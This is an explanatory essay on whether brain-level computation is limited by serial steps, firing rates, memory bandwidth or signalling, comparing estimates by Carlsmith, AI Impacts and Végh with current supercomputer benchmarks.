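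A shortage of neurons is a poor explanation for why we think about only one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how monkeys make simple perceptual decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. They suggest that the habit may go back to early animals, whose brains steered them towards food. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction, so it has little use for several plans at once. They also suggest that the neurons may in fact be busy switching and routing data between thousands of brief subtasks, 45 of which are needed to make tea. There is little direct evidence for either idea yet.

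A low output rate alone doesn't prove that a serial stage exists. Zheng and Meister calculated from published data that a tethered fly's turning force carried about 0.6 bits per second of information about the movement of its surroundings, roughly a hundredth of what a single neuron in its visual system can carry. The experiment tested only one dimension of flight, but it suggests that a large gap between the information rates of neurons and behaviour can arise without anything like deliberate thought. The delays that occur when tasks compete are better evidence for a serial stage.

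If there is such a stage, it is slow. The card champion took in 52 cards in 12.74 seconds, or one every 245 milliseconds, which is enough time for about 49 neuron steps. At that pace, an hour of deliberation would contain about 15,000 successive items, compared with 720,000 neuron steps. Each item would be a parallel computation with its own chain of a few dozen neurons.

Human chess players consider one move at a time, but chess programs split the search for a good move among many processors. A problem that people solve step by step may therefore not require another kind of machine to do the same. Finding out which tasks any machine would have to do one step at a time requires studying the tasks themselves.

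### Problems that resist parallel speedup

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this field, a problem counts as efficiently parallel if its depth, the number of steps that must happen in a row, grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of its size. The number of processors must also grow no faster than some power of the size itself. Adding a list of numbers in pairs qualifies, because its depth grows only as the logarithm of the list's length.

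Some problems that look serial can also be solved in few steps in a row. Imagine a machine with a single bit of memory and a list of a million instructions, each of which sets the bit to 1, sets it to 0, flips it or leaves it alone. To find the final value, any two neighbouring instructions can be merged into one by working out what the pair does to a 0 and to a 1. Merging all the pairs at the same time halves the list, so 20 rounds reduce the million instructions to one.

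The trick works only if the memory is tiny. With 100 bits, a table of what each instruction does to every possible starting state has more than 10^30 rows. Real instructions are often simple enough to allow some other shortcut, but no known shortcut works in general. Doing a long computation in few sequential steps usually requires this kind of increase in hardware, which is why more hardware can't easily make up for a limit on sequential steps.

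The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem with no known shortcut. The task is to work out whether a circuit of logic gates outputs a 1 or a 0, given its diagram and its inputs. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but it can take as many steps as there are gates. Any problem that a serial computer can solve in a reasonable time can be translated into such a circuit, and a parallel computer can do the translation quickly. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give fast parallel methods for all those problems, which is why most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

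*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tasks of interest in AI are hard to parallelise, like the circuit problem. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. One can build any computation out of the patterns these rules produce, so predicting a cell's state many steps later is in general as hard to parallelise as the circuit problem. The same is true of predicting the motion of colliding balls, because an arrangement of billiard balls can act as a computer. The paper extends the claim to planning a series of decisions and to answering mathematical questions step by step.

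The theory concerns the hardest cases. Some problems are much easier. For example, a formula gives the position of a lone planet orbiting a star a thousand years from now, without a simulation of every day in between. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general while most of the cases that occur in practice have parallel solutions, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. A method that cut a million steps to ten thousand would also be very useful, even if the problem still counted as serial. So the argument shows that no amount of parallel hardware is likely to remove every long chain of steps, but it doesn't establish how long a chain human-level reasoning needs.

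### Fixed layers and written-out reasoning

Today's language models can be used to test how much extra steps help. Most are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of their input at once through a fixed number of layers. A model with 100 layers runs its input through all 100 in sequence, whether the question is easy or hard. Earlier theoretical work, on which Liu and colleagues build, shows that a single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that a circuit of constant depth can solve. If theorists are right that some problems need more depth, one pass can't solve them in general, however wide the layers are.

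A model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate reasoning. Each token it produces joins the input, so the next pass can build on it. After 1,000 tokens, a 100-layer model may have run up to 100,000 layers in sequence. The theoretical results confirm that this lets a transformer solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass. Repeated passes don't always add much depth, however. Liu and colleagues proved that diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many rounds, gain only a constant amount of depth if the network used in each round is shallow and the model is well trained on a task with a fixed output size.

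Practical results also support this. Liu and colleagues report that, on four sets of mathematics problems, a model consistently did better by writing one long chain of reasoning than by writing several short ones with the same total number of tokens and taking a majority vote. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, voting stopped helping beyond a certain point, while longer chains kept improving the score until the model reached its limit on text length. In a simulated walking task for a humanoid robot, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096.

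These comparisons show that successive steps work better than some ways of using the same amount of computation in parallel. They don't show that the problems are inherently serial, because a majority vote is a crude way to use parallel hardware. None of the short attempts uses the results of the others, and a better way of dividing the work might close part of the gap.

The extra steps also don't have to be words. Xie and Alanwar cite work in which models that pass along lists of numbers or images did better on several tasks than models that reason in words. In people, too, a series of quick parallel passes, each using the result of the last, would explain how a brain limited to about 30 steps in a glance can still do long division. The resemblance is loose, since the cortex has many loops that a single pass through a transformer lacks.

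### Algorithms closed to slow hardware

If the brain has to keep its sequences of steps short, it may need more operations in total than a faster machine would. A commenter made this argument in response to an essay by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware and holds that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. The commenter asked Cannell to imagine an image-processing method that needed far fewer operations in total, but 1,000 of them in sequence for each image. At 5 milliseconds a step, a brain would take five seconds to process each image. Evolution could not have used such a method, so its absence from the brain is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

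The commenter illustrated the trade-off with the sine function. A programmer who must produce the sine of any number within two clock cycles has little choice but to store a giant table of answers. With ten cycles, the program can reduce the number to a standard range first and then use a much smaller table. With 200, it can calculate the answer and hardly needs any memory.

The commenter wasn't convinced that AI researchers would have found such methods by now, because researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain and might not have looked elsewhere. The commenter found it more plausible that long chains aren't much use for images, but saw less reason to be confident of this for reasoning and planning.

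Cannell agreed that the point was good and deserved more discussion than he had given it. But he thought parallel methods usually need only slightly more operations than serial ones, and generally use less energy overall once the energy for moving data is included. He added that designers who use billions of transistors to make a serial processor faster gain very little speed. He conceded more about delay, writing that the brain is strongly optimised for short chains of steps and that this may to some extent conflict with saving energy.

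Whether the extra work is slight depends on the problem. Adding a list in pairs takes no extra additions, but the million clerks with their directory make 50,000 times as many checks as the single clerk. Cannell's point about energy doesn't establish whether the extra work is slight either, because a method can use less energy on brain-like hardware and still need far more operations than another method on a different machine.

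The commenter suggested pairing a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one, which would handle the parts of thinking that the brain handles with a wasteful workaround. How much work this would save depends on how many such parts there are, and neither writer could identify one.

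## Can neuron counts and firing rates be multiplied into an amount of computing?

The usual way to estimate how much work a brain does, as opposed to how many steps it takes in a row, is to count synaptic events and assign each one a fixed amount of arithmetic. The estimate is then a product of three numbers:

Computing per second = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event

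Each synapse gets its spikes from a single sending neuron, so it receives them at that neuron's firing rate. A brain with 10^14 synapses (100 trillion) and an average firing rate of 1 Hz therefore has 10^14 synaptic events per second. The total is 10^14 FLOP/s if each event takes 1 FLOP to represent, or 10^15 FLOP/s if it takes 10.

Neurons can fire at 100 to 200 Hz in short bursts, and people who put a rate of that kind into the product get a much larger answer:

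| Firing rate | At 1 FLOP per event | At 10 FLOP per event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^14 FLOP/s |
| 1 Hz | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 10 Hz | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s |
| 100 Hz | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| 200 Hz | 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

The last two rows describe a brain in which every neuron bursts all the time, yet several well-known estimates use such rates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used 100 Hz in 1998, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 200 calculations per second for each connection in 1999. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the fullest survey of these estimates. The ones that use this product run from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, and Carlsmith traces most of the spread to the choice of synapse counts and firing rates. They all assume that a synaptic event is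 the right thing to count, so they would all be wrong if it were not.

### One addition per spike

The argument for 1 FLOP per event is that when a spike arrives, a program can simply add the synapse's strength to a running total that represents the receiving cell's voltage. Artificial neural networks also need a multiplication, because their units send graded values, which resemble firing rates more than single spikes. But a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so two operations per spike would probably be too many.

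The addition doesn't have to be very precise. Published estimates of the information stored in a synapse's strength range from a fraction of a bit to about 5 bits, and one estimate for the cell's voltage is 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. Precision matters when comparing the brain with chips, because a chip's peak rate depends on it.

Real synapses are more complicated than this. The channels that a spike opens take time to close, so its effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for computing this rise and fall. Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any transmitter varies from below 10% at some synapses to above 90% at others. Carlsmith doubts that modelling this randomness takes much arithmetic, though Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he consulted, thought it an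 open question. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for other omitted details.

The estimate depends even more on whether it includes computation at synapses when no spike arrives. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate leaves this out, but many brain simulations update every synapse at regular intervals. At one update per millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update. With an average firing rate of 1 Hz, about 999 of every 1,000 updates would find no new spike. Current AI hardware often does similarly unnecessary work by multiplying by zeros, which some newer designs try to avoid. Carlsmith regards this inefficiency as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's tasks require. If he is wrong, the estimate rises about a thousandfold at that firing rate.

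### What the energy supply allows

Nobody can record from every neuron in a brain, but researchers can measure how much energy the brain uses and work out roughly what a spike costs. When a neuron fires, charged particles flow through its membrane, and molecular pumps burn fuel to push them back. The spike also causes further flows at the synapses it reaches. Even silent neurons use energy, because their membranes leak and the pumps have to keep running. Subtracting this resting cost gives an estimate of the average rate:

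Average firing rate = (energy supply − resting costs) ÷ (number of neurons × energy per spike)

In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an energy budget of this kind for the brain's grey matter, showing how energy use would divide among processes at a mean rate of 4 Hz. In 2003 Peter Lennie used energy use to estimate the rate itself. Carlsmith reports Lennie's result for the cortex as 0.16 Hz, or about one spike every six seconds. Even when Lennie chose every parameter to underestimate the energy a spike uses, he got only 0.94 Hz. He calculated that an average of 1.8 Hz would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that 13 Hz would use more than the whole body, so the brain could not come close to sustaining an average of 100 Hz.

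The method has weak points. The calculated firing rate is inversely proportional to the energy per spike, so if Lennie's estimate of that energy is twice the true value, the true rate is twice his figure. His figure is also for the cortex, which has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and some cells elsewhere, such as the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are much more active. Finally, the firing rate should be averaged over synapses rather than neurons, because a cell with many outgoing synapses causes more synaptic events with each spike.

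Recordings from living brains mostly give rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz. These rates are probably too high, because electrodes detect cells by their spikes, and experimenters can easily miss a cell that rarely fires. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. If the other 10% averaged 5 Hz, the average across all the neurons would be about 0.5 Hz. That would remove much of the apparent conflict between recordings and the energy budget.

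The research group AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence to estimate a firing rate of 0.1 to 2 Hz. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 Hz, giving most weight to evidence about energy use. He thinks 10 Hz is possible only if Lennie is wrong by one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He adds that the brain's energy supply may rule out some combinations of synapse count and firing rate. If a neuron with 10,000 synapses uses more energy per spike than one with 1,000, it must fire less often on the same energy supply, so multiplying the highest synapse count by the highest firing rate probably gives an overestimate.

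### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, wrote the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Someone can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a better design might need fewer.

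He compared four ways of getting an answer:

| Method | Evidence | Result for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The arithmetic needed to model signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Functional | Programs that do the job of one part of the brain, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s from different models of the retina |
| Limit | The brain's energy use and the least energy that erasing a bit can take | A ceiling of around 10^22 bit erasures per second |
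| Communication | The rate at which signals pass between neurons | Around 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which extends the product of synapses and firing rates. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz and 1 to 100 FLOP per event, synaptic events need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He then adds the computation needed to work out when each neuron fires. This can be substantial, because a program may have to check neurons roughly as often as it processes synaptic events. There are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but an average synapse receives a spike once a second or less, while each neuron may have to be checked a thousand times a second.

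The amount of computing needed depends on the model of the neuron. For 10^11 neurons, applying the simplest kind of threshold function to each neuron's total input every 10 milliseconds takes about 10^13 FLOP/s. A more flexible model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the flow of charged particles through the membrane, take 120 FLOP per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider these equations more detailed than necessary.

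Learning is one of Carlsmith's largest uncertainties. Some of the changes involved are slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Other changes depend on the timing of spikes to within a few milliseconds. Simple rules for adjusting a synapse take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and the standard method of training artificial networks roughly doubles or triples the computing needed to run them. Carlsmith therefore allows at most 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning too. He thinks the remaining signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, matter to the brain but add little to the total, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes.

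The functional method is appealing because it doesn't require deciding which biological details matter, but its results vary even more. Treating the retina as a simple detector of edges and motion gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain. Using deep networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The edge detector omits known functions of the retina, such as anticipating motion, while the networks may do far more arithmetic than necessary. Scaling up is also uncertain because the brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, synapses, energy use or something else.

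The limit method needs only a rough calculation. A brain uses about 20 watts, and at body temperature erasing one bit physically requires at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain can therefore erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP a computer would need to replace it. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

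He concludes, and repeats in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. For comparison, he used NVIDIA's V100 accelerator, which peaked at about 10^14 FLOP/s. The MI455X's peak for 16-bit numbers is about 50 times higher, or five times his central figure.

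Carlsmith warns against reading too much into such comparisons. He assumes that the machine has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and he estimates the computing needed to run a capable system, not to create one. Training can take far more computing than running. One image-recognition network needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but 10^19 to train. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him tended to favour low figures.

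More fundamentally, he warns that neuroscientists don't yet know how the brain processes information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, but nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe everything, they found interesting patterns but did not learn how the chip worked. The central figure of 10^15 is therefore an informed guess that could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

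### A neuron as a deep network

The highest serious estimates come from people who think that a neuron does much more than add. Carlsmith lists a 2015 estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s by the computer scientist Tim Dettmers. Dettmers argued that branches of a dendrite can produce their own spikes, so a single cell resembles a small convolutional network, the kind that recognises images by sliding filters over them. He considered his figure a lower bound because it left out the work of proteins and genes inside the cell. His emphasis on dendrites has some support from researchers who recorded from the dendrites of living animals and found spikes there five to ten times as often as in the cell body.

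A weakness of his estimate is that it assigns nearly all the computing to the cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but has only a tenth of its mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy. In rare cases, people are born without a cerebellum. Some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, though others describe severe impairments. If nearly all the brain's computing happened there, one would expect its absence to be devastating in every case. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that a machine could do without the equivalent of a cerebellum, since skills such as surgery and calligraphy may depend on it.

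David Beniaguev and his colleagues provided more direct evidence in a study released as a preprint in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021. They fed random patterns of spikes to a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict its response millisecond by millisecond. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. That network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the simulated neuron's voltage. Given one moment with a spike and one without, it would rate a spike as more likely at the correct moment about 99% of the time.

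Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. Their effect depends on the voltage already present and lasts a relatively long time, so inputs that arrive near one another can interact. When the researchers removed this effect from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computing the larger network would require. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps for each of 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take 3.4 million. The total, rounded up, is 10 million pairs of operations per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons, it is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate.

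Beniaguev and his colleagues describe their network's size as an upper bound, because someone might find a smaller one that works as well. They also required it to predict the neuron's exact voltage as well as its spikes, though other neurons may be affected only by the rough timing of the spikes. Much simpler networks have done well on less demanding tests. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and her colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a detailed model neuron's response, compared with 82% for a single-layer network.

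Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to expect dendrites to add little to the FLOP count. A dendrite is a branching tree, so it can't have more junctions than inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and then applies a threshold function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Even a separate function for every input would raise the total to no more than about eleven times the original.

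This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the program processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step. At 1 Hz, only about one input receives a spike in any given millisecond, so a program that counts only spikes does about one addition per millisecond. Recalculating 100 branches in that time would multiply its work by a hundred or more, unless the program can skip inactive branches. Dendrites therefore remain a real source of uncertainty, though Beniaguev's result is too indirect to establish that the brain's abilities require 10^21 FLOP/s.

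### Copying a machine and matching it

A program that imitates a neuron has to reproduce its responses, including any that make no difference to what the brain can do. Carlsmith compares this to predicting a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't necessarily do whatever a supercomputer can. Beniaguev's group proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly by training a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. Success would be strong evidence that the neuron is very powerful. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that it would work.

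Multiplying a chip's transistor count by its clock speed can greatly overestimate its computing power. Someone who didn't know how a V100 chip works might count 1 FLOP for each of its 20 billion transistors at each tick of its clock, about a billion times a second. The resulting estimate, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, would be 200,000 times the chip's actual peak. Something similar happened when enthusiasts simulated an old microprocessor transistor by transistor. The original ran at about a million cycles per second. The simulation ran at about a thousand, on a computer whose own clock ran at about a billion, so each simulated cycle took roughly a million cycles of the host.

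Brains may contain this kind of excess too. If many neurons carry the same signal to average out noise, a digital machine could represent the signal once. Experiments suggest that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A program that tracked those ten quantities might need far less arithmetic than one that tracked every spike. But nobody knows how much of the brain's activity can be summarised this way without losing something important.

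An estimate can also be too low, because investigators may miss the process that matters, or because the brain may exploit chemical or electrical effects that use few of its resources but take a lot of computing to simulate digitally. Carlsmith finds the reasons for expecting a lower requirement stronger overall. He admits, however, that it is easier to argue that some amount is enough than to prove that a task can't be done with less. The comparison with transistors supports him on one point. Even if copying neurons takes a very large amount of computing, that isn't evidence that doing what they do takes as much. But the comparison doesn't show how much less would be enough.

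### One second of brain activity

Suppose one second of brain activity amounts to 10^15 operations in 1,000 successive steps, and the operations within each step are independent of one another. The operation count is Carlsmith's central estimate. Each step lasts one millisecond, about as long as the fastest chemical synapse takes, and contains a trillion operations on average.

A single processor core that does 10^9 operations per second needs a million seconds, or about 12 days. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second finishes in one second, as the brain does. With unlimited hardware, all trillion operations in a step could run at once. If each step took one nanosecond, the 1,000 steps would take one microsecond, a millionth of the brain's time. No real machine could come close to this, because it would need a trillion arithmetic units and would have to pass results between them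 within each nanosecond.

Changing the assumptions one at a time separates the roles of firing rate and latency:

| Assumption | Work (operations) | Depth (steps) | One core | Chip sustaining 10^15 per second | Unlimited hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10^15 | 1,000 | 12 days | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| Average firing rate ten times higher | 10^16 | 1,000 | 116 days | 10 seconds | 1 microsecond |
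| Each neuron step takes 5 ms instead of 1 ms | 10^15 | 200 | 12 days | 1 second | 0.2 microseconds |

A higher firing rate adds work by producing more synaptic events, but these can happen in parallel, so the chain of sequential steps doesn't get longer. Slower signalling means that fewer sequential steps fit into a second. If the number of synaptic events stays the same, so does the amount of work, and neither the single core nor the chip finishes noticeably sooner.

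A brain can therefore take more steps per second than the average firing rate of its neurons. A neuron that fires once a second on average may still respond within a few milliseconds when the right inputs arrive, and the next neuron can respond a few milliseconds later. If each of the 30 or so neurons in a chain took a second, people would need half a minute to spot an animal in a photograph, rather than 150 milliseconds.

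## Is moving signals harder than doing the arithmetic?

An arithmetic unit can't add two numbers until both have reached it from memory. A chip's peak FLOP/s assumes that the numbers always arrive in time, which is realistic only if a program uses each number many times after fetching it. A program that multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, does this. It fetches 2 million numbers, uses each of them 1,000 times, and does about 2 billion operations. A program that simulates a synapse, by contrast, fetches the synapse's strength for a single addition and, at an average firing rate of 1 Hz, doesn't need it again for about a second.

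Supercomputer rankings show roughly how much speed a machine can lose this way. The TOP500 list ranks machines by High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that solves a dense set of equations and reuses its data heavily. High-Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG) solves equations in which most coefficients are zero, so the program does only a few operations on each number it fetches. According to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), the Chinese machine LineShine came first on both tests. It reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL but only 2.2 × 10^16 on HPCG, or 1% as much.

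The order of the machines also differs between the HPCG ranking and the main list. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku came third in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranking but ninth on the next main list, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

### A hundred trillion synapses in memory

Suppose a network has 10^14 synapses, and a program running on AMD's MI355X chips stores the strength of each synapse in one byte. A byte has 8 bits, and the highest published estimates for a synapse are about 5 bits. The MI355X is the accelerator in Lux, a new American supercomputer. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, and the figures for the whole machine imply a peak of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip on 8-bit numbers. AMD rates the chip's memory bandwidth at 8 terabytes per second.

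| Task | Amount | MI355X chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every synapse | 10^14 bytes | 348 |
| Read every synapse once a second | 10^14 bytes per second | 13 |
| Read every synapse every millisecond | 10^17 bytes per second | 12,500 |
| Do one operation per synapse each second | 10^14 operations per second | 0.02 |
| Do one operation per synapse each millisecond | 10^17 operations per second | 20 |

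One chip can do far more arithmetic than the network requires at one operation per synapse per second. Even Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would use only a fifth of the chip's peak. But storing the synapses takes the memory of 348 chips. With the synapses spread over that many chips, reading them once a second is easy, because each chip can read its entire memory in 36 milliseconds.

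Reading every synapse every millisecond would take 12,500 chips, 625 times as many as the arithmetic, and their arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. A program can avoid most of this by reading only the synapses where a spike arrives. But memory delivers data in blocks of, say, 64 bytes, so if the program scattered the synapses at random, it would fetch 64 bytes to use one. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, it would then need the bandwidth of 800 chips. Storing each neuron's outgoing synapses side by side largely solves this, because the program then reads about 1,000 neighbouring bytes for each spike.

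One byte per synapse is optimistic, because the program also has to store where each synapse leads. An address for one of 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, or about 5 bytes, which raises the total to 6 bytes per synapse and the number of chips to 2,084. Regular wiring would allow shorter addresses.

Spikes also have to travel between chips. If neurons connected at random, the 1,000 synapses of a typical neuron would be spread across about 330 of the 348 chips, so almost every spike would have to reach almost every chip. At a firing rate of 1 Hz and 5 bytes per spike, each chip would receive about 470 gigabytes per second, while a network card in a cluster of this kind typically carries 50. Real neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so a program that keeps neighbours on the same chip could greatly reduce this traffic.

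Companies that run language models face a similar shortage of bandwidth. They reduce it by answering many users at once, so that each number fetched from memory is used for all of them. A simulation could do the same with many copies of one brain, each receiving different inputs. This works only while the copies have the same synapse strengths, which would diverge as the copies learned different things.

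A brain doesn't have the problem in this form, because a synapse's strength is stored where the spike arrives. But the brain still has to carry the spikes, and some researchers have tried to measure its computing power by that signalling alone.

### Signals per second

The speed at which a computer moves signals can be measured in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. An edge is a link between two nodes in a network. For the Graph500 ranking, each computer builds a large random network and then runs timed searches from 64 random starting nodes. Each search spreads outwards one link at a time, like Hillis's method for finding the shortest path. The score is the number of edges in the part of the network that the search covers, divided by the time it takes.

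AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) applies the unit to the brain by counting each synaptic event as one edge crossed:

TEPS = number of synapses × average firing rate

Multiplying 180 to 320 trillion synapses by the group's range of 0.1 to 2 Hz gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS.

AI Impacts preferred measuring communication to counting operations for several reasons. Spikes carry nearly all the brain's long-distance messages and are fairly easy to count, whereas nobody knows how many operations a neuron performs. The brain also seems to devote a lot of its resources to communication. AI Impacts estimated that communication uses at least 10% of the brain's energy, and axons make up a substantial part of its mass. Large computers have a similar problem, because the number of connections needed for fast communication grows faster than the number of processors. AI Impacts reasoned that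 if communication limits the brain, it probably limits computers with similar abilities too, although a machine with a different design might have a different limit.

The group called its estimate "relatively independent" of those based on computation. This is true of the hardware test, but the brain estimate multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate, just as estimates of the brain's FLOP/s do, without the last factor. If the assumed firing rate is ten times too high, both estimates are ten times too high.

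The comparison also rests on assumptions about what a spike and an edge have in common. A spike's exact timing might carry more information than one step of a search, though one of the page's authors expected this to make a difference of less than a factor of two. It leaves out messages inside neurons. The networks also have different shapes. A node in the test has about 32 links, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts thought this mattered little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of edges. It also expected the brain's many short connections to make its network easier to handle than a random one.

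A more serious difference is that a search can skip edges. Once a search has reached most of the network, a fast program has each remaining node check its neighbours until it finds one that the search has already reached, and then ignore the rest. The TEPS score still counts the ignored edges. A brain simulation can't skip synaptic events this way, because each one changes the receiving cell's voltage. A computer with the same TEPS score as a brain may therefore process far fewer spikes.

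### The 2015 forecast

When AI Impacts made its estimate, the American supercomputer Sequoia held the record at 23 trillion TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's range and about a thirtieth of the top. RIKEN (2025), the Japanese institute that runs Fugaku, reported about 204 trillion in June 2025. NVIDIA took first place on the November 2025 list with 410 trillion, using 8,192 H100 accelerators in a commercial data centre. That is 23 times the bottom of the brain's range and nearly two-thirds of the top.

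NVIDIA's test network had 2.2 trillion nodes, more than 20 times the number of neurons in the brain. But it had only 35 trillion edges, while AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. The run shows that computers can reach a brain's TEPS on a large network, though not yet on one with as many connections as a brain.

AI Impacts also forecast when matching the brain's TEPS would cost $100 an hour. It used a price of $0.26 an hour for each billion TEPS, without explaining where the figure came from. At that price, the brain's range of 18,000 billion to 640,000 billion TEPS costs about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If the TEPS a dollar can buy grows tenfold every four years, as AI Impacts assumed, the cost falls to $100 an hour in 6.7 to 12.9 years, or about 2022 to 2028. The page gives this as "seven to thirteen years" in one place and "seven to fourteen" in another.

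Large networks have not become cheaper nearly that fast. If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, a common range in 2025, NVIDIA's cluster costs $16,000 to $25,000 per hour, or 4 to 6 cents per hour for each billion TEPS. The price has fallen by a factor of about 4 to 7, whereas the forecast implied a factor of about 400 by late 2025. At these rates, matching the low end of the brain's range would cost roughly $700 to $1,100 an hour, and matching the high end would cost roughly $26,000 to $38,000.

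The forecast did much better on small networks. The best entry in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) list, which ranks machines by energy efficiency, is a single 64-core computer that scored 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts. Ten of them would match the bottom of the brain's range, and ten computers of that size should cost well under $100 an hour. But the test network had only 67 million nodes, about one for every 1,500 neurons in a brain. Ten computers searching ten small networks also don't have to pass signals to one another, which is the hardest part of the job.

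### Végh's objection

János Végh argues that the difficulty of passing signals among processors makes it impossible to simulate a whole brain on any amount of conventional hardware. In *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* (2019), he applies Amdahl's formula with a very broad definition of the serial fraction. It includes all the time that processors spend sending messages, waiting for each other, competing for shared memory, starting and stopping parallel tasks, and context switching (putting one task aside to load another). *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (Végh, 2019) adds the time that signals take to travel through the machine.

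Végh's most distinctive argument concerns the time step. Simulators commonly advance all the neurons by one millisecond, exchange spikes, and begin the next millisecond. In *Do we know the operating principles of our computers better than those of our brain?*, Végh and Berki (2020) call this interval a "biological clock period" and note that it is a million times longer than a processor's clock cycle. Végh takes the smallest possible serial fraction to be roughly one biological clock period divided by the length of the run. A ten-second run contains 10,000 one-millisecond steps, so he concludes that parallel processors can't speed it up by more than about 10,000 times.

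Végh concluded in 2019 that processor-based simulators "surely cannot simulate the whole brain", especially not in real time. His 2020 paper, *Which scaling rule applies to large Artificial Neural Networks*, put the practical limit at "a few dozens of thousands" of neurons.

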